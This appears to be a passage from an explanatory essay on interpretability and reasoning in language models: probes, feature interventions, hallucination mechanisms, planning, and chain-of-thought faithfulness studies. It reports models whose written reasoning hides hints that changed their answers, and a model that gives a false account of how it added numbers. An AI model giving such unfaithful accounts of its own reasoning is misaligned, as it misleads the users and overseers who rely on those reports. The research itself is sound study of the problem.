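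A model that answers "Sydney" however it is asked for Australia's capital might represent Sydney as the capital and use that representation to answer questions about embassies and parliaments. Or it might only have a strong link between the words "capital", "Australia" and "Sydney". More questions can help distinguish the two, since a model with the representation should also place the parliament in Sydney. But a set of separate word links could give all the same answers.

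Abstention is similarly ambiguous. A model might decline to give Ellingsen's birthday because it found no information about her, or because its developers had trained it to decline questions about little-known people. Asking about an obscure botanist whose birthday was in the training text would help distinguish these cases. But if the model declined again, the reply wouldn't show whether it had failed to learn the date or had withheld it.

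## Measurements inside the network: signals of knowledge, intermediate steps and planning

To find out why a model declines to give an obscure botanist's birthday, researchers have to examine the network activity that led to the refusal. They mostly do this through probing, which reads information out of the activity, and intervention, which changes the activity to see what happens to the output.

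### Reading activity and changing it

To build a probe, researchers might run a model on several hundred sentences labelled true or false and record each sentence's vector at one layer. They then look for a direction along which the vectors for true sentences lie further than those for false ones. The score of a new sentence is the projection of its vector h onto that direction w. If the vectors had two numbers instead of several thousand, h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8) would give a score of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

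A probe that sorts sentences correctly shows that an observer can extract the information from the network, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a thermometer on a parked car's bonnet can indicate whether the car was driven recently, even though heating the bonnet would not make the car move.

In an intervention, researchers change the vector partway through a forward pass and let the remaining layers run. Subtracting 2.6w from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), which scores zero and is otherwise unchanged. Adding a multiple of w raises the score. If the output then changes as expected from the label, later layers must depend on activity in that direction. Intervention is therefore stronger evidence than probing that the network uses the pattern researchers have found, which it must do for the pattern to count as a representation.

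The size of the change needed to produce an effect also matters. A large enough change can put a network into a state that no ordinary text would produce, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works.

### Directions that separate true from false

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran open Llama 2 models on simple statements, such as where a city is or what a Spanish word means. A probe trained on one topic often worked on another. When they added the probe's direction to a model's activity on a false statement, the model became more likely to label the statement true. Subtracting the direction from its activity on a true statement had the opposite effect.

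Hadas Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probed models for signals of error while the models answered questions. The signal was strongest at the tokens that carried the answer, such as the name of a city partway through a sentence. Sometimes a model gave a wrong answer in most samples and the right one in a few, and the probe could pick out the right one. But a probe trained on one kind of question often did badly on another, so there may be several signals of error instead of one.

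These results count against the bullshit argument's premise that nothing in the system tracks truth, and against Shanahan's claim that a model's internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. In the models tested, something inside the model varies with whether fairly simple statements are true. That signal could still be tracking something that usually accompanies truth, such as how often people write the sentence. Testing probes on popular misconceptions would help to distinguish truth from popularity, because a probe that scored the misconceptions as true would be tracking popularity.

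Levinstein and Herrmann found that some probes fail on negated sentences, which is a more serious objection. If a probe labels both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan" as false, the state it reads can hardly be called a belief.

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found two relevant directions. Along one, true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they contain "not". Along the other, the order reverses in negated statements. Invented scores show how this could mislead a probe:

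| Statement | Truth direction | Direction that reverses with "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Paris is in Japan" (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| "Paris is not in Japan" (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Paris is not in France" (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can separate true from false using either direction or their sum, and nothing in its training favours the truth direction. If it uses the sum, it scores every negated sentence as zero. Training it on both kinds of sentence solves the problem.

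This reply better satisfies the requirement that a belief be coherent than the requirement that the model use it. Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed how a model labelled statements when a prompt asked for labels, but they don't establish that the same direction affects the model's answer when somebody asks for a birthday.

### A refusal that a familiar name switches off

Researchers can also break a network's activity down into features, which are directions that are active on only a few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Javier Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that were active for well-known films, songs, cities and athletes, and others that were active for unknown ones. Strengthening the "known" features could make a model invent facts about a person it had no information on, while strengthening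 the "unknown" features could make it decline to answer about someone famous.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained a second, more readable model with 30 million features to imitate part of Haiku's computation. For a given prompt, they traced which features in the second model strengthened or weakened which others, and grouped features with related meanings. This gave them a hypothesis about Haiku, which they tested by intervening on Haiku itself.

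One of their prompts was about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise. When the researchers gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it wrote that the sport was pickleball. When they asked for Batkin's sport in a conversation with the assistant, it apologised and declined. They traced the difference between this refusal and a correct answer about Michael Jordan as follows:

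1. The format of a conversation with the assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the user asks.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups.
4. With the refusal out of the way, features for Jordan and for sports make "basketball" the most probable reply.

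So this model declines by default, and recognising a name removes the default. Nothing in the Batkin prompt does so.

The model also produced a false answer of its own accord. Asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's own authors, it declined. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the refusal, although it didn't have the title of a paper to give. They then changed the activity of the "known answer" features in all four cases:

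| Question | Original reply | Change to "known answer" features | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, including chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weakened | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthened | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper by other people | Weakened | Eventually declines |

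Some interventions didn't work. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most of the others worked only with changes that were large compared with the features' ordinary activity. The researchers think this means they have found only part of the mechanism.

This mechanism, though partial, helps explain the botanist example. Refusal in this model seems to depend on whether the name is familiar, so the model might decline to give her birthday even if the date were somewhere in its weights. The reverse mistake, answering because the name is familiar when the date is unknown, could explain why DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, whose name appears on many research papers that don't mention when he was born. But nobody seems to have traced how DeepSeek-V3 produced that reply, and it may work differently from this model.

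Lindsey and colleagues describe these features as a possible basis for a simple kind of knowledge about what one knows. They leave open whether the model detects that it has a fact or only makes a plausible guess from how familiar the person is. The Karpathy case looks like such a guess. People make this fairly sensible guess too, for instance when they hear a quiz question about a favourite band, say "I know this one" and then find that they don't.

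The mechanism also bears on one objection to the word "hallucination", which is that it suggests a momentary lapse in a system that normally gets things right. The objection is fair for a pretrained model, which is working normally when it guesses a sport for someone it doesn't know. But the assistant has a process that usually stops such guesses, and that process failed in the Karpathy example. "Lapse" is a reasonable word for this failure, although the model failed to hold back a guess rather than misperceiving something.

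### Two steps to Austin

The same study looked for intermediate steps in correct answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have stored the whole sentence, or it might get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for Dallas that activated features for Texas. These combined with features for "capital" to raise the probability of "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that lead the model to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something else. In the most convincing test, they replaced the Texas features with California features recorded from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which there would be no reason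 to expect if it relied on a stored link from the whole sentence to "Austin".

A direct link from Dallas to Austin was also active, in parallel with the two-step route, so describing the model as only reasoning or only remembering would be incomplete.

In a medical example with a similar structure, the researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain under the ribs and a headache, and asked the model for one further symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not mention the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's most probable suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

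These cases weaken the claim that a forward pass only matches the prompt to similar text. They show less clearly whether the model is making an inference or an association. Gottlieb and colleagues could describe Dallas, Texas and Austin as a chain of associations. But "Texas" leads to "Austin" here only in combination with "capital", and replacing "Texas" with another state leads to a different capital. That looks more like applying an operation to whichever state is present. However, the model must have learned each state's capital separately, so one could also see the second step as a set of fifty learned links.

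### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A system that chose each word without looking ahead could still rhyme by picking a suitable word at the end of the line. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

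The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped raise the probability of "like" partway through the line, because "like a" is a convenient lead-in to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the new line ended in that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention had an effect only at the line break.

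Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how training on next-token prediction can produce features like this, even though a rhyme word at the end of a line does little to predict the line's first word. Training adds up the loss over all the positions in a text. Later positions can draw on activity at earlier ones through attention, so an error in predicting the tenth word also adjusts the computation at the first. They call this "pre-caching". The network also applies the same weights at every position, so something it learns because it is useful in one place may appear in others where it isn't.

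Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial task. Each sequence began with random tokens and continued with whichever token had most often followed "A" in the random part. To do well, a network has to record which tokens follow "A" while it processes the random part. This information doesn't help it predict the next random token, but it needs the information later. Networks trained normally learned the task, but networks could not learn it when the researchers blocked the training signal that travels back from later positions.

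A rhyme chosen at a line break fits the same description, though they did not study poems. Their result removes one reason to think that a next-token predictor can't prepare anything beyond the next token, but it also gives a reason to expect the preparation to be patchy. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, they found that probes read a square's state less accurately when the square had no bearing on the next legal move.

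Anthropic's summary concludes that models "may think on much longer horizons" than one word. "Plan" is easier to defend than "think" here, because the model had more than one candidate for the end of the line and its choice affected the words leading up to it. In this example, the model planned ahead by only a single line of verse. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method sometimes misses the plan.

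### What the model did with 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 differently from the way most people learn, which is to add the last digits, carry the one and then add the tens. One set of features estimated the size of the answer, combining "about 36" and "about 60" to get "about 92". Another set used only the last digits, and worked like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model correctly answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

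The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A stored answer to "36 + 59" wouldn't help the model predict a publication year, so this is good evidence that the network has a procedure it can reuse.

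The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They repeated their analysis on this longer conversation and found the same features behind the answer 95, so the model's explanation did not match the method they had found. They suggest this is because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, while training shaped its way of adding without anyone describing it.

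This is close to confabulation in the broad sense, which covers false explanations of one's own behavior. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers cited the quality of identical stockings because quality is a normal reason for choosing a pair. Likewise, carrying the one is a normal way to add. Both explanations are what a listener would expect, but they leave out what actually produced the choice or the answer.

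The comparison fails on belief, because a person who confabulates believes the story, and nobody has found a state in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represents carrying the one as what it did. It is also unclear whether the account is a false report. If "I" in the reply refers to the network, the account is false. If it refers to the Assistant as a character, the model may simply have given the character a sensible way of adding, as a novelist might. And a user who asks "How did you get that?" often wants to know how to do the sum, in which case the reply is a good answer. "Confabulation" suits the first reading if the word is used without requiring belief. Its narrow sense, a false memory of one's past, fits much less well.

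### Words active inside the network but absent from the text

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues searched for intermediate steps across many prompts. They introduced a method for listing the words that a model's activity disposes it to produce, whether or not it produces them. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

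The method starts from how small changes in one layer's vector affect the network's final vector, at the same position and at later ones. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

J is a table of numbers that converts a vector from the middle of the network into its average effect at the end. Applying the model's usual last step to the result gives a ranked list of words. Because the effect is averaged, the list reflects what the activity would generally lead the model to write, not only its effect in one sentence. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table.

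On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers could also exchange one word for another. They measured how strongly the activity pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", swapped the two amounts and left everything else alone. Here are some of their results:

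| Prompt | Swap | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider for ant | 8 | 6 |
| Couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night" | Fight for light | "the coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Name the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish for French | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Spanish for French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
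| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish for French | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The swap was tested on 50 two-step questions, with each replacement chosen at random from the same category. It produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. To check whether the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals had its effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers did.

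The researchers also tested whether one swap would work for many questions. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to China's. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. For anyone who thinks reasoning requires steps that work for any content, this is some of the best evidence so far that language models reason, though it is plainly uneven.

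As the last row of the table shows, the model kept writing Spanish after the swap, so whatever keeps its text in Spanish doesn't depend on the pattern it uses to name the language. Removing the ten most active words at each position also harmed some abilities much more than others. Sonnet 4.5 still did well at judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero in the most severe version of the test. On ordinary text it remained fluent, and its errors tended to be plausible but generic, like much false output.

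In one control, Gurnee and colleagues built ordinary probes for the unstated step in 90 questions, such as "China" in a question that implied China without naming it. They split each probe into the part that the lens could read, roughly 10% to 15% of it, and the rest. Swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the readable part. The intervention therefore showed that the network hardly used most of the information the probes detected when it answered the questions.

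Some of the experiments tested a model's reports about itself. When the researchers inserted the pattern for "lightning" while the model was processing a question about whether it could detect an implanted thought, it usually reported lightning. That report depends on the model's internal activity, unlike the account of carrying the one. So whether a model describes its own activity accurately may depend on whether it can put that kind of activity into words.

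### Whether this amounts to a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to a "global workspace", an idea that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed for the human brain in 1988. Much of what a brain does goes on without awareness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the examples of adjusting posture and controlling breathing. People can describe and reason about only a small part of what their brains do, such as planning a shopping trip. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim that their models have something with a similar function, but take no position on whether the models experience anything.

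Anthropic published invited responses from outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, welcomed the comparison but listed several differences. In the brain, loops between regions sustain the contents of the workspace, whereas a forward pass runs through the model's layers once. The lens finds about 25 active words at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory, although many of the words overlap in meaning. Dehaene and Naccache also wanted better evidence that a concept enters the model's workspace all at once, as it does in people. Gurnee and colleagues then ran further tests, which partly supported this.

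Dehaene and Naccache also mention the addition case. They compare it with experiments in which people give fictitious explanations of their own choices, and suggest that models and people may share this limit on introspection. They note that the evidence for models is still thin.

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, writes in the same commentary that he reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company. He is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a space of this kind. He is less sure about the more detailed claims, some of which may have other explanations or may not hold for other models. His replication is valuable because most of the other evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models. The commentary is not fully independent either, since Anthropic chose the commentators,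 and Dehaene and Naccache used Claude to help write their first draft.

Patrick Butlin and three colleagues consider the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability research has produced so far. But they remain very uncertain, since a workspace might be enough for consciousness only in a living brain, or only together with senses and emotions. *J-Space*, an explainer on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, similarly concludes that the study does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

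When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active words, the models described their own "stream of consciousness" in flatter, more mechanical language. The same change appeared when the models described a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The suppressed activity therefore seems to support vivid writing about experience in general, so the result is poor evidence that a model is reporting an experience when it describes itself. The study gives people who believe that only conscious beings think little reason to change their minds.

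### How much of the network anyone has seen

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and warn that even these explanations capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The published cases show that a mechanism exists in one model on particular prompts, but not how common it is. Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, and newer models may decline questions, plan rhymes or add numbers in other ways.

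People also chose the labels. A researcher looks at passages in which a feature is active, decides that they have Texas in common, and labels the feature "Texas". One of the features in the Dallas example was active mainly on text about Texas law and government, which has no particular connection with the question. Labels such as "known answer" are even riskier, because they seem to describe what the model knows. "Active for familiar names" would be more cautious and would fit the Karpathy case better. In their favour, the researchers fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects of intervening.

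The readable substitute that Lindsey and colleagues trained reproduces the network only approximately, leaving a remainder that nobody can interpret. It also does not explain the network's attention patterns, which it takes as given. This hid an important step when the model gave the opposite of "small", because the model did part of the work by changing which parts of the text its attention layers drew on.

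The Jacobian lens has different limitations. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It lists active concepts without showing how they relate to one another, and the researchers could not interpret the list at some positions. They also cannot yet predict which tasks will depend on the patterns it finds.

Both studies mostly explain what happens before a model produces its next token. A model that writes out its reasoning can also keep intermediate results in the text. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active words while Sonnet 4.5 solved school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly. They think the written steps held results that the model would otherwise have had to carry in its internal activity.

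## Experiments on the written reasoning that products label "thinking"

Products that label a model's written reasoning "thinking" combine three claims: that the text helps the model reach the answer, that it reports what produced the answer, and that producing it is thinking. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, humming may help a chess player concentrate, but it doesn't report how she chose her move. A journalist can report accurately how a team scored without helping it score.

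### What the extra text does for the computation

A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of a calculation the model can do before it produces the next token. Information moves through the layers in only one direction, so a result computed in the last layers can reach the first ones only if the model outputs it as a token, which then becomes input to the next pass.

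Suppose that a user asks a model with 80 layers for 58 × 46. If the model answers at once, the first digit has to come out of 80 layers of processing. If it writes 20 tokens of working first, the digit comes out of the twenty-first pass, after up to 1,680 layers in sequence. The working might be:

1. 58 × 40 = 2,320
2. 58 × 6 = 348
3. 2,320 + 348 = 2,668

Writing down "2,320" also stores it, so the network doesn't have to keep the number in its internal activity while it works out 58 × 6. Sampling makes each stored result definite. The network might give "348" a probability of 90% and "358" 8%, but later passes receive only the number the sampling routine picked. If the routine picked "358", the model would probably add it to 2,320 correctly and give the wrong answer, 2,678.

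Extra passes through the model can help even when the text stores nothing. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman (2024) trained small models to print rows of dots before answering. With the dots, the models solved two artificial tasks that they couldn't solve by answering immediately. The models needed special training to use the dots, and a dot can't store an intermediate result such as "2,320". But the experiment shows that text can help a model reach an answer even when a reader can't learn from the text how the model did so.

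### Training on the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran a more elaborate version of this experiment with text that looks like reasoning. They trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes of 30 × 30 cells. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search through it, and a correct route. The records came from A*, a standard search program that always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

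f = g + h

where g is the distance already travelled to the cell and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. Because A* follows exact rules, the researchers could check every line of the records that their trained models printed.

They then shuffled the records, so that each maze was paired with the search from another maze but kept its own correct route. The table gives the percentage of new mazes that the models solved. All three models had trained on 500,000 mazes without loops.

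| Test mazes | Trained on routes only | Trained with correct records | Trained with swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Long corridors, no loops | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Open caves with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |

The model trained on swapped records never printed a valid search of the maze it was given, yet it did about as well as the model trained on correct ones. Among models trained on mazes with loops, the one trained on swapped records solved 89.1% of new mazes of the same kind, compared with 56.2% for the one trained on correct records. In a smaller experiment, accuracy dipped when the researchers swapped only some of the records and recovered as they approached swapping all of them. They infer that a consistent format matters more than a meaningful one.

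Training on correct records didn't guarantee correct reasoning either. On the hardest mazes in another test, only 52% of the correct routes came after a valid search. Further training that rewarded correct routes raised the swapped model's accuracy from 83.3% to 99.5%, but its records were still never valid.

It seems odd that an irrelevant search helps. Perhaps the network works out the route while printing the record, much as Pfau's models computed while printing dots. Rofin and colleagues' work on "pre-caching" makes this plausible, since training on later tokens also adjusts the computation at earlier ones. It remains a guess because Valmeekam and colleagues didn't look inside their networks.

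### The case against "thoughts"

Many of the same researchers argue that people should stop using mental words for this text. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) prefer the neutral phrase "intermediate tokens". They accept that the tokens improve accuracy, but deny that users can rely on them to show how a model reached its answer.

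One of their reasons is that developers usually reward only the final answer, so nothing in this training keeps the text before it correct. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and they report that accuracy fell when DeepSeek trained a version that wrote readable English. They also think people mistake length for effort. A model trained on complicated mazes often printed very long searches when the researchers gave it an open field with no walls, and still failed to find the way across.

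Kambhampati and colleagues suggest viewing the text as a learned addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely and need not make sense to anyone. People wrote one such addition, "Let's think step by step", by hand, and on this view the model has learned to write its own.

Kambhampati and colleagues are less persuasive about the word "aha", which DeepSeek's researchers found in R1's output and presented as a sign of sudden insight. They reply that a model has no internal state that could suddenly change, because the pass after "aha" differs from the one before only in having one more input token. That describes the input fairly, but it doesn't show what happened inside the network before it printed "aha". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" active well before the word appeared in a poem. Something similar might precede "aha", or the model might just be imitating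 people who write that way. We could find out only by measuring.

The models in the maze experiments were trained only on mazes, so the results might not apply to large models. A large model first learns from text in which people's working usually does bear on their answers. But Kambhampati and colleagues say they have seen similar results with ordinary pretrained models from the Llama and Qwen families. Models they trained to answer questions using incorrect intermediate steps did better than models trained on correct steps.

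But the content sometimes matters. Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on long worked solutions in mathematics and programming. Wrong calculations in the solutions did little harm, but accuracy dropped considerably when the researchers deleted or reordered steps. The model seems to have learned how one step should follow another, even from examples with wrong numbers.

These experiments change what a model learns from, so they don't show whether a finished model uses the particular words it writes. Researchers test that by editing the text while the model is working. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that models could often still reach the right answer. The effect of the changes depended heavily on the task. If a model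 still answers 2,668 after someone changes its "348" to "358", it didn't get the answer by adding up what it had written.

Gurnee and colleagues' result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 points the other way. When they suppressed the model's internal activity, written working protected its accuracy on school mathematics. A general claim that the text is either essential or decorative is therefore hard to defend. A model may not need the text for an easy sum, but in a long calculation the text may contain numbers that exist nowhere else.

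### What the text leaves out

Researchers seldom know what produced an answer, so they usually test the faithfulness of written reasoning by changing something that affects the answer and seeing whether the text mentions it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023. In one experiment, they gave a model several example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model then tended to choose A for a new question and wrote plausible reasons for that choice without mentioning the pattern.

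In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with built-in written reasoning. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. The hint might be a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, or the answer itself, included in data attached to the question. If a model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint very probably changed the answer. The researchers then checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

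When models used a hint in the prompt to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Training that rewarded correct answers increased disclosure at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

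In the other 75% of Claude's replies, a user would have seen arguments for C and no mention of the professor. Even if each step in those arguments is true, they are a poor guide to why the model changed its answer. This is a serious problem with labeling the panel "thinking", because people open it to find out how the model reached its answer.

The hints were very easy to use, though. A model can copy "C" in a single pass, without writing out any steps. In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment with clues that took several steps to decode. When models couldn't use a clue without writing out the steps, their reasoning nearly always showed them using it. Text that a model needs for its calculation is therefore much more likely to reveal what the calculation was about. Anthropic's low rates probably don't apply to problems that a model has to work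 through in writing, such as a page of algebra.

Models can also produce misleading reasoning when nobody has planted anything. A researcher can ask whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube and, in a separate conversation, whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine. A model that answers "yes" both times has contradicted itself, and it may give a plausible argument for each answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for contradictions of this kind and finds that models with built-in reasoning are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

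*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews the research and describes a similar advantage for QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 over ordinary models. But that comparison used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, a user's opinion. The review also includes evidence that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and type of reasoning, so a single percentage for a model can be misleading. In one study it covers, the reasoning a model wrote before its answer seemed more faithful than what it told the user afterwards.

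OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, and Kambhampati and colleagues note that Google and Anthropic don't show their leading models' full reasoning either. A summary could omit a professor's opinion even if the full reasoning mentioned it.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Even if the written text helps and reports accurately, producing it might not amount to thinking. Researchers at Apple approached this question by asking how well the ability holds up as a problem grows. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust:

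- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** make n red and n blue checkers change places along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** ferry actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
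- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks to match a given pattern in as few moves as possible.

Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. Models without written reasoning did at least as well as those with it on easy puzzles. Written reasoning helped on moderately hard ones, but beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero with or without it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

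The reasoning got longer as the puzzles got harder, but unexpectedly began to shrink near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though most attempts were well under the length limit. Surprisingly, models also did no better when the prompt contained a complete method for solving the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suspect this is because the web has fewer examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles.

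The first two of these results are awkward for someone who uses "thinks" to predict behaviour. We would expect a person thinking about a harder problem to spend longer on it, at least until they gave up, and to benefit from instructions.

### Reasoning or typing

Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which the model Claude Opus had written. The reply pointed out a plain mistake in the River Crossing tests. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, so Apple's program had marked models as wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles.

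Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested whether a model would print very long lists. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens. In one replication, a model described the pattern and then wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve a 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always succeeded, although he ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely.

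Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger River Crossing puzzles from a revised version, but noted that most models had already failed on the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable. They had a stronger answer to the objection about length. In eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, an error that abbreviation alone doesn't explain. They also objected that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are widely available, so producing one doesn't show that a model can carry out the steps.

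Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each reply short, they asked the model for a few moves at a time and restarted from the current position. It still had trouble from about eight disks. In River Crossing, it solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The bigger puzzle is easy because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is over. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

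Small mistakes can also produce a sudden collapse without any change in how a model works. Suppose that it gets each move right 99% of the time. The chance of a perfect solution is then 0.99 multiplied by itself once for every move:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It describes a test in which models had to list the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves requested grew, and the decline matched the pattern expected if small random errors accumulate.

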